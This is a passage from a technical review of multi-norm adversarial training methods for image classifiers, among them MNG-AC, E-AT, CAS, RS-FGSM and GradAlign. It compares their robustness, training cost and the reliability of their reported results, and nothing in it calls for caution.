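With $\beta$ at 12, the consistency term can easily be larger than the classification loss. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original image, 0.4 on the attacked version and 0.8 on the noisy version. The mean probability is 0.7 and the consistency loss is 0.111, or 1.34 when multiplied by 12. The classification loss on the attacked image is $-\log 0.4 = 0.92$.

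The generator has no correct outputs to learn from, since nobody knows in advance which noise makes a classifier robust. Madaan and colleagues instead judge the noise by what happens to a classifier that trains on it, which is an example of meta-learning. Each batch involves three updates:

1. **A trial update of the classifier.** The trainer takes one gradient step on the noisy images, which gives temporary weights $\hat\theta = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cls}}(\theta, x^{\text{aug}}, y)$.
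2. **An update of the generator.** The trainer measures the loss of the temporary classifier on the attacked images and changes the generator's weights to reduce it.
3. **The real update of the classifier.** The trainer returns to the original weights $\theta$, creates new noisy images with the improved generator, and takes a step on $L_{\text{total}}$.

In the generator's update, the attacked images are already fixed, so the generator can affect the loss only through the temporary weights. For a small learning rate $\alpha$,

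$$L_{\text{cls}}(\hat\theta, x^{\text{adv}}, y) \approx L_{\text{cls}}(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}, y) - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cls}}(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}, y)\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cls}}(\theta, x^{\text{aug}}, y).$$

The loss falls most when the two gradients point the same way. The generator's training therefore favours noise that pushes the classifier's weights in the direction that also helps against the attack, rather than noise that acts as another attack. Because SAT changes the attack from batch to batch, the noise has to help against attacks in all three norms.

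### Learned noise against plain random noise

In their ablation, Madaan and colleagues started from SAT and added the other parts. For the middle row, they replaced the learned noise with plain Gaussian noise and kept the consistency loss.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 union | CIFAR-10 average | Hours | SVHN union | SVHN average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 86.6% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 5.5 | 26.2% | 51.0% | 7.6 |
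| SAT, consistency loss and random noise | 80.3% | 40.6% | 55.4% | 6.8 | 31.1% | 53.5% | 8.7 |
| MNG-AC (learned noise) | 81.7% | 41.4% | 57.2% | 8.4 | 34.2% | 57.4% | 11.9 |

On CIFAR-10, adding the consistency loss and random noise provides 5.6 of the 6.4 points gained in union accuracy, but lowers clean accuracy by 6.3 points. Learning the noise adds the other 0.8 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with three runs and a standard deviation of 0.7 points for the full method. The evidence for learned noise is stronger for average accuracy on CIFAR-10, where it adds 1.8 points, and on SVHN, where it adds 3.1 points to union accuracy and 3.9 to average accuracy.

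The ablation adds plain random noise and the consistency loss together, so it is unclear how much the noise contributes. The paper's results for TRADES give some reason to credit the loss. TRADES is an older method that penalises differences between predictions on the original and attacked images, without adding random noise to the comparison. When trained on l-infinity attacks, it reached 48.9% accuracy under those attacks, compared with 44.9% for standard adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was 2.1 points lower. A run of SAT with a consistency loss between only the original and attacked images would have settled the question.

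### How MNG-AC compares with the other methods

MNG-AC has the highest average accuracy of the multi-attack methods on CIFAR-10, at 57.2% compared with 54.1% for maximum-loss training. Its union accuracy of 41.4% is 1.3 points below that of multi steepest descent, but MNG-AC took half as long to train. On SVHN, the two methods have nearly the same union accuracy, 34.2% and 34.1%, and MNG-AC has a much higher average accuracy.

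Madaan and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 by 64 pixel images, with budgets of 4/255 for l-infinity, 80/255 for l2 and 2000/255 for l1. MNG-AC again had the highest average accuracy, at 39.1%, but its union accuracy was 28.1%, against 29.8% for maximum-loss training. A network trained only on l-infinity attacks had a union accuracy of 29.4%, though an appendix table gives 19.8% for the same network. It took 4.3 hours to train, compared with 13.2 for MNG-AC. If the higher figure is right, training on three norms brought almost no benefit in the worst case at these budgets. Whether a multi-norm method is worth the extra training time therefore depends partly on the evaluator's choice of budgets.

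All these methods train on the kinds of attack used to test them, and *MultiRobustBench* classes SAT, average-loss training, maximum-loss training and multi steepest descent as defences with full knowledge of the attacks. Against spatial attacks not used in its training, MNG-AC did better than average-loss training on SVHN (65.0% against 58.7%) but slightly worse on CIFAR-10 (52.4% against 54.2%).

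The l1 results are the least reliable part of the comparison, since AutoAttack had no l1 version when these experiments began. Madaan and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 network trained only on l1 attacks had 80.7% accuracy under l1 attacks and 0.0% under both l-infinity and l2 attacks. The 80.7% is probably too high. Maini and colleagues trained a network similarly and measured 7.9% l1 accuracy at a budget of 12 once they included attacks that use no gradients. Croce and Hein (2021) also found, in *Mind the box*, that training on l1 PGD is prone to catastrophic overfitting.

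They then built a stronger l1 attack and an l1 version of AutoAttack, and retested a multi-norm network from Madaan and colleagues on 1,000 images. Its accuracy was 51.9% at an l1 budget of 12, down from the 55.0% first reported. It was 60.6% at a budget of 8, while the paper gives about 65% for MNG-AC at 7.8. The slightly larger budget explains only a fraction of a point of this difference.

The correction hardly affects MNG-AC's union accuracy, which depends on the l-infinity attacks, but it weakens the case for the method's lead in average accuracy, much of which comes from l1 attacks. Madaan and colleagues reported that MNG-AC was about 11 points ahead of multi steepest descent under l1 attacks. In the retest, their network led one that Maini and colleagues had trained with multi steepest descent by 2.4 points at a budget of 8 and 5.4 points at a budget of 12. The two networks had different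 training set-ups, so this is not a clean comparison of the methods, but the original 11-point lead looks too large.

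## Choosing attacks with unequal probabilities: E-AT and Calibrated Adversarial Sampling

SAT trains on each norm in about a third of the batches, regardless of how well the network handles it. Two later methods also run one attack per batch, but they adjust the probabilities during training. Extreme norm Adversarial Training (E-AT), which Croce and Hein introduced in their work on fine-tuning, leaves out l2 attacks and chooses between l1 and l-infinity according to how often each fools the network. Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS) chooses among 21 attacks according to how much training on each has recently helped.

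E-AT and CAS both take about as long as SAT. E-AT usually adds one or two points of union accuracy, mostly from dropping l2 attacks rather than from using unequal probabilities. CAS clearly beats SAT in average accuracy on only one of three datasets.

### How l1 and l-infinity training can cover l2

For a linear classifier, robustness to l1 and l-infinity attacks guarantees some robustness to l2 attacks. Let $w$ be the weights and $m$ the amount by which the score would have to fall to change the answer. The largest drop an attacker can cause is $\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1$ under an l-infinity budget and $\epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$ under an l1 budget. If the classifier withstands both, neither product exceeds $m$. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so

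$$\|w\|_2 \le \sqrt{\|w\|_1\,\|w\|_\infty} \le \frac{m}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}}.$$

The largest drop under an l2 budget is $\epsilon_2\|w\|_2$, so no l2 change smaller than $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$ can succeed. Croce and Hein use CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for l1 and 8/255 for l-infinity, which put this bound at 0.61, above the usual l2 budget of 0.5.

The three-input classifier from the first section, with weights (3, −2, 1) and a score of 0.4, withstands l-infinity changes up to 0.067 and l1 changes up to 0.133. The formula guarantees that it also withstands l2 changes up to 0.094, which is slightly below the true l2 limit of 0.107.

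Croce and Hein get almost the same radius, 0.62, from a geometric argument. A linear classifier that withstands two changes to an input also withstands any weighted average of them. If it withstands every change within the l1 and l-infinity budgets, it therefore withstands all weighted averages of those changes, and the set of these averages contains an l2 ball of that radius. The largest l2 ball inside the union of the two budgets has a radius of only 0.22, which would be too small.

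This is only a conjecture for deep networks, which are at best piecewise linear. To test it, Croce and Hein fine-tuned a network with several pairs of budgets, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24, keeping the product constant. If averages count, l2 robustness should be about equal for all the pairs; otherwise, the guaranteed radius should range from 0.13 to 0.44. The measured l2 robustness was similar for all the pairs. They also found that during maximum-loss training the l2 attack almost never produced the highest loss of the three, so leaving it out would have changed little.

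The argument fails when the l2 budget is larger than the predicted radius. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, raised the l2 budget to 1.5. A network trained with E-AT then had a union accuracy of 25.5%, limited entirely by l2 attacks, while maximum-loss training reached 35.6%. Croce and Hein recommend dropping l2 only when the predicted radius exceeds the budget, which rules out both this case and their own MNIST experiment, where the predicted radius was about 1.7 and the budget was 2. In the MNIST experiment, SAT had a union accuracy of 53.9% and E-AT had 50.6%.

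### The rule for choosing between the two norms

E-AT picks norm $p$ for the next batch with probability

$$\frac{\text{rerr}_p}{\text{rerr}_1+\text{rerr}_\infty},\qquad p\in\{1,\infty\},$$

where $\text{rerr}_p$ is the share of training images that the network gets wrong under that attack. The trainer keeps a running average of this share from the batches that used the attack, so the rule needs no extra attacks, and resets it after every epoch (a full pass over the training data).

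Suppose a network trained only on l-infinity attacks misclassifies 51.9% of test images under l-infinity attacks and 92.3% under l1 attacks. If its training errors are the same, E-AT will pick l1 for 64% of batches. When the errors reach 55.7% for l-infinity and 51.3% for l1, the share of l1 falls to 48%. The rule is a mild correction, since l1 would get only two-thirds of the batches even if every l1 attack succeeded and only half of the l-infinity attacks did.

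### Fine-tuning for several norms in three epochs

Croce and Hein started with a PreAct ResNet-18 that was robust only to l-infinity attacks and fine-tuned it for three epochs with each method. The table gives means over five random seeds, with the standard deviation for union accuracy.

| Method | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
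| SAT | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% ± 0.3 | 161 |
| Average loss | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% ± 0.4 | 479 |
| Maximum loss | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% ± 0.6 | 466 |
| Multi steepest descent | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% ± 0.2 | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% ± 0.8 | 160 |

E-AT matches maximum-loss training in a third of the time. Its 1.2-point lead over SAT is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. However, a version of E-AT that chose between l1 and l-infinity with equal probability also had a union accuracy of 42.2%, so the whole gain in this experiment came from dropping l2.

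The unequal probabilities help somewhat more when the starting network is weak against l-infinity attacks, the hardest of the three. Starting from a network trained on l1 attacks, SAT reached 38.2%, the equal-probability version 39.6% and E-AT 40.3%. From an l2-trained network, the figures were 37.2%, 38.9% and 39.4%.

Fine-tuning is fast mostly because the network already has some robustness. Three epochs of E-AT on an undefended network gave a union accuracy of only 29.8%. Fine-tuning is also practical for very large networks, such as a WideResNet-70-16, for which one epoch of adversarial training takes more than an hour and a half. Croce and Hein raised this network's union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% in three epochs, though its l-infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%.

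### Training from scratch and on ImageNet

The methods that need more compute keep more of their advantage when training starts from random weights. Each entry below is the mean of three runs, again with an l1 budget of 12.

| Method | ResNet-18 union | Seconds per epoch | WideResNet-28-10 union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 40.4% ± 0.7 | 161 | 45.7% ± 0.6 | 925 |
| Average loss | 40.1% ± 0.8 | 479 | 45.1% ± 1.1 | 2,771 |
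| Maximum loss | 44.0% ± 0.7 | 466 | 47.4% ± 0.8 | 2,479 |
| Multi steepest descent | 43.9% ± 0.8 | 306 | 46.9% ± 0.1 | 1,554 |
| E-AT, equal probabilities | 42.4% ± 0.6 | 163 | 45.1% ± 0.7 | 939 |
| E-AT | 42.4% ± 0.7 | 160 | 46.4% ± 0.3 | 921 |

On the larger network, dropping l2 did not help by itself, and E-AT's lead over SAT was only 0.7 points. The larger networks were also tested on eight kinds of attack that no method had trained on, including patches, fog and JPEG distortions. E-AT had a union accuracy of 15.9% over these attacks, compared with 15.3% for maximum-loss training, 13.8% for SAT, 10.9% for average-loss training and 2.0% for training on l-infinity alone.

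These tables use an l1 budget of 12, so they are not directly comparable with those of Madaan and colleagues, who used about 7.8. The larger budget makes the attacker stronger, yet SAT's union accuracy on a WideResNet-28-10 rose from 35.0% in their paper to 45.7% here. The improvement must come from other differences, such as the stronger attack and the version of the TRADES loss that Croce and Hein used to train this architecture. They also retrained MNG-AC, the full method of Madaan and colleagues, with its original code and the larger budget. It reached 43.3%, below SAT, but it was trained without the new loss, so this result does not show that learned noise is harmful.

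Croce and Hein also fine-tuned models for a single epoch on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The budgets were 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 255 for l1, for which the formula predicts an l2 radius of 2. A ResNet-50 trained on l-infinity attacks began with a union accuracy of 0.0%, which SAT raised to 19.4% and E-AT to 21.7%. SAT raised the union accuracy of an l2-trained ResNet-50 from 13.5% to 21.1%, and E-AT raised it to 23.1%. E-AT led by about two points in both cases, but the paper doesn't report the spread across seeds for ImageNet.

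The absolute figures may be too high. Jiang and Singh ran E-AT on the same l-infinity-trained ResNet-50, tested it with the full AutoAttack on all the test images, and measured 17.8%. For a vision transformer, they measured 23.4%, while Croce and Hein had reported 26.7%. Their method, RAMP, runs both the l1 and l-infinity attacks on every image and penalises differences between the two predictions. RAMP reached 20.9% on the ResNet-50 but takes about twice as long per epoch as E-AT.

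### Independent tests of SAT

SAT and average-loss training have the same average gradient, so one would expect them to perform similarly. In all of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 comparisons, the two methods differ by at most 0.6 points in union accuracy over l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. Jiang and Singh copied their SAT figures from Croce and Hein, so those figures are not a further test.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on a different set of attacks: l2, l-infinity, a spatial attack that moves pixels slightly, and an attack that shifts colours. Choosing one attack at random per batch gave a union accuracy of 30.8%, compared with 30.4% for average-loss training and 37.4% for maximum-loss training. Training to the best epoch took 13 hours with random choice, 52 with average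 loss and 61 with maximum loss.

Choosing attacks at random again saved three quarters of the training time without lowering union accuracy relative to average-loss training, but its union accuracy was again well below that of training on the worst case. All three methods had an average accuracy of about 54% over the four attacks, so the average did not reflect the seven-point difference in union accuracy.

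### Forgetting and parameter drift

Fine-tuning on one attack at a time can greatly reduce robustness to earlier ones. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned an l2-trained network for ten epochs on the spatial attack alone, and its accuracy under l2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. Ten more epochs on l-infinity attacks cut its accuracy under the spatial attack from 54.5% to 11.2%. After a final round on colour shifts, its union accuracy over the four attacks was 2.5%.

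Dai and colleagues then extended E-AT's rule to any number of attacks, so that each round drew from all the attacks known so far. This raised the final union accuracy to 29.4%. Maximum-loss fine-tuning reached 36.0%, but its last round took 3.6 times as long. Penalizing the distance between the network's outputs for original and attacked images, in both the initial training and the fine-tuning, raised the sampled version to 34.9%.

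Wang, Wei and colleagues, who introduced CAS in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, attribute this kind of forgetting to parameter drift: training on one attack moves the weights too far from a region that is robust to the others. Suppose fine-tuning on a new attack moves the weights a distance $\|\Delta\theta\|$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the average loss over the old and new attacks, $\psi$ the angle between $g$ and the new attack's gradient, and $\lambda$ the largest curvature of the average loss. To second order, the average loss changes by at most

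$$-\|g\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\|\Delta\theta\|^2,$$

which is negative as long as $\|\Delta\theta\| < 2\|g\|\cos\psi/\lambda$. With $\|g\|=1$ and $\lambda=10$, the safe distance is 0.1 at an angle of 60 degrees and 0.017 at 85 degrees. At 90 degrees or more, the bound allows no safe step.

This explains why switching attacks every batch is safer than training on each for several epochs. The weights do not move far in one direction before training on another attack corrects their course. However, the argument is local, and Wang and colleagues do not measure whether real fine-tuning runs exceed the threshold.

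### Attack choice as a bandit problem

SAT can still draw the same attack several times in a row, and it doesn't account for which attacks help or harm robustness to the others. CAS treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide plays between slot machines that have paid well and ones that are still unfamiliar. Each attack is a machine, and the reward is the improvement in robustness from training on it.

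The reward $R_v$ for attack $v$ has two parts. The first measures the model's progress against $v$. The trainer fits a straight line to the logarithm of the loss over the last few times $v$ was used and takes the negative of the slope, so a falling loss gives a positive reward. The logarithm makes changes in loss comparable between attacks with large and small losses.

The second part measures the effect on other attacks. For each other attack $k$, the trainer compares the losses at its two most recent uses and divides the credit among the attacks used in between:

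$$R_v^{\text{tradeoff}}=\sum_{k\neq v} w_k\,\frac{n_{v,k}}{\sum_j n_{j,k}}\,\log\frac{L_k^{\text{prev}}}{L_k^{\text{curr}}}.$$

Here $n_{v,k}$ is the number of times attack $v$ occurred in the interval and $w_k$ is a weight for the importance of attack $k$. The first part of the reward is also multiplied by the attack's own weight. CAS then computes a score and a probability for each attack:

$$\tilde R_v=\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log\sum_j N_j}{N_v}},\qquad \pi_v=\frac{w_v\tilde R_v}{\sum_j w_j\tilde R_j}.$$

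$N_v$ is the number of times attack $v$ has been used, starting from 1, and $\alpha$ is 10 in the main experiments. The square root is the exploration term, which favours attacks that have been used less often. When the counts add up to 100, this term is 1.52 for an attack with a count of 4 and 0.48 for one with a count of 40.

### One step by hand

Suppose there are three attacks with equal weights of 1, and the first six batches went like this:

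| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | l-infinity | blur | fog | l-infinity | fog | blur |
| Loss | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.35 | 1.10 |

1. **Progress on l-infinity itself.** The log loss fell by log(2.00/1.80) = 0.105 over three batches, a reward of 0.035 per batch.
2. **Effect on fog.** The fog loss fell from 1.50 to 1.35, and l-infinity was the only attack in between, so it gets the full credit of 0.105.
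3. **Effect on blur.** The blur loss rose from 1.00 to 1.10, a change of −0.095. One of the three batches in between used l-infinity, so it gets a third of the blame, −0.032.
4. **Score.** The total reward is 0.109, and $\exp(10 \times 0.109)$ is 2.97. Each attack has a count of 3, so the exploration term is $\sqrt{2\log 9/3} = 1.21$, and the score is 4.18.

The same steps for the other attacks give:

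| Attack | Own progress | Effect on others | Total reward | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.109 | 4.18 | 44% |
| blur | −0.024 | 0.053 | 0.029 | 2.54 | 27% |
| fog | 0.053 | −0.011 | 0.042 | 2.73 | 29% |

Blur gets the lowest probability although it is the only attack whose loss is rising. E-AT gives more batches to attacks that the network handles badly, whereas CAS gives more to attacks on which training is improving the network. If training on an attack brings no improvement, CAS tends to use that attack less, and only the exploration term keeps it from being dropped.

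The rewards are also noisy because successive losses come from different batches of images. Some of the fall from 2.00 to 1.80 may have occurred only because the second batch was easier.

### The experiment with 21 attacks

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a PreAct ResNet-18 for ten epochs on l-infinity, l2, l1 and 18 semantic attacks, such as snow, blur and JPEG distortion. They adjusted the strengths of the semantic attacks so that, under most of them, the CIFAR-10 network classified between 20% and 60% of images correctly before fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, each norm-bounded attack had a weight of 6 and each semantic attack a weight of 1. On the house-number dataset SVHN, the snow, blur and fog attacks had the weight of 6.

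The table shows weighted average robust accuracy over five runs and training time averaged over the three datasets. PCGrad computes a gradient for every attack, removes the conflicting parts, and then combines the gradients.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 51.41% ± 0.40 | 27.53% ± 0.46 | 55.91% ± 0.73 | 2,387 |
| E-AT | 51.50% ± 0.33 | 27.62% ± 0.48 | 56.32% ± 0.71 | 2,391 |
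| Fixed cycle | 51.23% ± 0.15 | 27.12% ± 0.30 | 53.03% ± 0.49 | 2,375 |
| Average loss | 51.46% ± 0.23 | 27.43% ± 0.32 | 56.33% ± 0.41 | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 52.07% ± 0.15 | 28.14% ± 0.16 | 57.58% ± 0.36 | 47,824 |
| CAS | 51.79% ± 0.35 | 27.99% ± 0.37 | 57.76% ± 0.67 | 2,408 |

SAT and average-loss training again perform nearly equally, but SAT is about 20 times faster with 21 attacks. CAS leads SAT by 0.38 points on CIFAR-10, 0.46 on CIFAR-100 and 1.85 on SVHN. The standard errors of these differences are about 0.24, 0.26 and 0.44, so the two CIFAR leads could be due to chance, but the SVHN lead is almost certainly real.

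The cross-attack reward seems to account for the gain. Without it, CAS scored 51.42%, 27.54% and 55.77%, practically the same as SAT. Removing the exploration term lowered the scores by at most 0.23 points.

The fixed cycle, a comparison missing from the original SAT paper, goes through the attacks in a set order based on their weights. Random order has no clear advantage on the two CIFAR datasets, but on SVHN it is 2.9 points better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the fixed sequence. Alternatively, the cycle may do worse because it places repeats of a heavily weighted attack close together, in which case spacing rather than randomness would explain the gap.

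### What the weighted average can hide

On CIFAR-10, CAS did better than SAT on semantic attacks, averaging 50.7% against 49.0%, but worse on norm-bounded attacks, with 52.9% against 53.8%. The overall ranking therefore depends on how the attacks are weighted. With the same networks, CAS would lead by 1.3 points if all 21 attacks counted equally, but the lead would disappear if each norm-bounded attack had a weight of 12.

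The average score can hide a failure against a single attack. Each semantic attack makes up 1/36 of the CIFAR-10 score, so a fall from 50% to zero under one of them would lower the average by just 1.4 points, and gains of three points on each of the other 17 would offset it. Union accuracy would reveal such a failure, but Wang and colleagues don't report it. This matters because *MultiRobustBench* tested 16 defended networks on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each and found that, despite progress on the average, all of them did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

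### Whether the convergence proof applies to networks

Wang and colleagues prove that CAS converges to a single best set of weights $\theta^*$, with an expected squared distance that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The proof assumes strong convexity: for some $\mu > 0$, at any weights $\theta$ and for every mixture of attacks that CAS uses,

$$\langle\nabla L_t(\theta),\,\theta-\theta^*\rangle\ \ge\ \mu\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2.$$

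In other words, a small enough gradient step always leads closer to $\theta^*$. Deep networks do not satisfy this condition, because swapping two different hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. The swapped version of $\theta^*$ is therefore just as good, and the gradient there is zero, so the left side of the inequality would be zero and the right side positive.

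The assumption also requires the same $\theta^*$ to be best for every mixture of attacks. If the best weights against blur differ from the best weights against l-infinity attacks, changing the mixture moves the optimum, so the proof excludes the conflicts that CAS is designed to manage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that strong convexity is idealised. Their proof also needs a learning rate that shrinks over time, but their experiments kept it at 0.1. Even if the assumptions hold, the result also covers SAT's constant probabilities, so it is not a reason to prefer CAS.

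## Random noise before a single attack step: RS-FGSM and N-FGSM

SAT saves time by running one attack per batch, but each attack still takes 10 or 20 gradient steps. Single-step training, usually with FGSM, needs much less compute. But at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, training on plain FGSM ends in catastrophic overfitting, where the model suddenly loses all robustness to multi-step attacks.

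To prevent this, RS-FGSM and N-FGSM add random noise to the image before the attack step. In short training runs on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM works up to a budget of 6/255 and RS-FGSM up to 9/255. N-FGSM, which uses more noise, has worked up to 24/255, the largest budget its designers tried. But RS-FGSM becomes unreliable at 8/255 in longer runs, and N-FGSM fails at 8/255 on a set of medical images.

### What a single step saves

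Each gradient step on the image takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does each weight update. Ordinary training therefore needs one pair of passes per batch, FGSM training needs two, and seven-step PGD training needs eight. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured 25 seconds per epoch with FGSM and 105 seconds with seven-step PGD, which is close to the expected ratio of four.

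They also borrowed two techniques that speed up ordinary training: half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run. With these techniques, FGSM from a random start reached 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 in 6.3 minutes on one graphics card, and seven-step PGD took 17.5 minutes. The original code of Mądry and colleagues, which trains a different network, took 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of the time saved therefore came from the faster recipe, and using one attack step instead of seven made training 2.8 times faster.

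### What catastrophic overfitting looks like

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a plain FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then, within one epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have thought the network had improved.

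This can happen because FGSM training lowers the loss only at the point the attack reaches. Suppose the loss is 0.5 at the original image, 3.0 halfway along the attack's path and 0.4 at the end. FGSM goes straight to the end, so training measures only the loss of 0.4. An attack with smaller steps finds the peak. Training can therefore achieve a low loss by curving the loss surface, without making the network robust.

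Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending with gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim\text{Uniform}[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^d.$$

It equals 1 where the loss is linear, which makes FGSM exact, and is close to 0 where the two gradients are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

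The failure can also occur in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at a perturbation size of 10/255 in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the failure. In deep networks, they could not trace the failure to particular filters.

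*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* examines the event more closely, using copies of the network saved every 25 batches. The collapse took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse, making the failure even harder to notice. The only early sign was that the FGSM and PGD attack directions began to diverge 200 to 300 batches beforehand.

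### RS-FGSM: a random start and one step

Wong and colleagues, who coined the term catastrophic overfitting, proposed RS-FGSM, where RS stands for "random start". For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Draw a random change $\eta$, uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ for every colour value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x+\eta$.
3. Add a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
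4. Clip the total change to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and update the weights on the resulting image.

In one formula, the change is

$$\delta = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\eta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big).$$

The recommended step is $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$, or 10 brightness levels for a budget of 8. If the noise raises a value by 5 and the step raises it by 10, clipping reduces the total change from 15 to 8. If the noise lowers the value by 6 and the step raises it by 10, the total change is 4 and clipping has no effect.

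Wong and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. Training with a single attack step from the unmodified image gave 0.00% robust accuracy, while a random start with a step of 8/255 gave 44.01%. Increasing the step to 10/255 raised this to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 reduced it to 0.00%.

Wong and colleagues also tried starting from the perturbation left over from the previous batch, which gave 42.37% even without added noise. They concluded that the exact starting point doesn't matter as long as it isn't the image itself.

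Wong and colleagues' claim that RS-FGSM is as effective as PGD training holds against the 45.80% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues originally published, but not against PGD training with the same modern recipe. That baseline reached 50.69%, though it took 69 minutes to train, compared with 12 for RS-FGSM. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues computed the exact robustness of small networks at a budget of 0.1 and found 96.8% for RS-FGSM and 96.7% for PGD training. Exact verification rules out the possibility that RS-FGSM had only made the networks hard to attack.

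### The failure at 10/255 and the size explanation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained networks at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255, with five random seeds per budget. RS-FGSM worked up to 9/255 on CIFAR-10 but had 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Stopping training before the collapse recovered part of the lost accuracy. At 16/255, the best RS-FGSM checkpoint had 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

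Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves each colour value by exactly $\epsilon$ up or down (apart from values with a zero gradient), so the network never trains on changes in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD examples in which every change was rounded to the nearest extreme, $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training. PGD training therefore works about as well without the variety, although a single-step method might still benefit from it.

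Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation smaller. Consider one colour value, measured in units of $\epsilon$, and suppose the attack pushes it upward. With noise between −1 and 1 and a step of 1, the result is uniform between 0 and 2. Clipping sets half of the outcomes to exactly 1 and leaves the other half uniform between 0 and 1, with a mean square of 1/3. The overall mean square is

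$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac23,$$

and its square root is 0.82. Plain FGSM always moves by 1. For any step up to $2\epsilon$, the formula that Andriushchenko and Flammarion derive is

$$\text{root-mean-square change}=\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}.$$

With the recommended step of $1.25\epsilon$, the root-mean-square perturbation is $0.89\epsilon$, or about 7/255 at a budget of 8/255. A step of $2\epsilon$ raises it to exactly $\epsilon$, the same as plain FGSM, because every value ends at the limit. RS-FGSM collapsed at this step size with a budget of 8/255.

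A smaller perturbation helps because FGSM treats the loss as linear, and the error grows roughly with the square of the distance. If the random start helps only by making the perturbation smaller, shortening the FGSM step should work equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no noise, keeping the best checkpoint. It reached 45.35% robust accuracy at 8/255, almost as high as the 45.60% for RS-FGSM and well above the 36.35% for FGSM with the full step.

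### GradAlign

Shortening the step has a cost: the network never trains on the largest changes that an attacker can make. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore proposed GradAlign, which keeps the full FGSM step and penalises poor gradient alignment. The trainer adds

$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

to the loss, with a new random $\eta$ for each image. The noise here only selects a second point at which to check the gradient, and the attack itself is deterministic.

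GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget up to 16/255, and also at 24/255 and 32/255. Its clean accuracy matched that of ten-step PGD training, and its robust accuracy was closer to PGD's than the other fast methods' was. But it requires differentiating through a gradient, so training takes about three times as long as with FGSM.

The weight $\lambda$ also needs tuning. Other researchers found that the default value did not prevent the collapse in longer runs at 8/255, and they had to use about three times that value. In another group's experiments at 16/255, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs.

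### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

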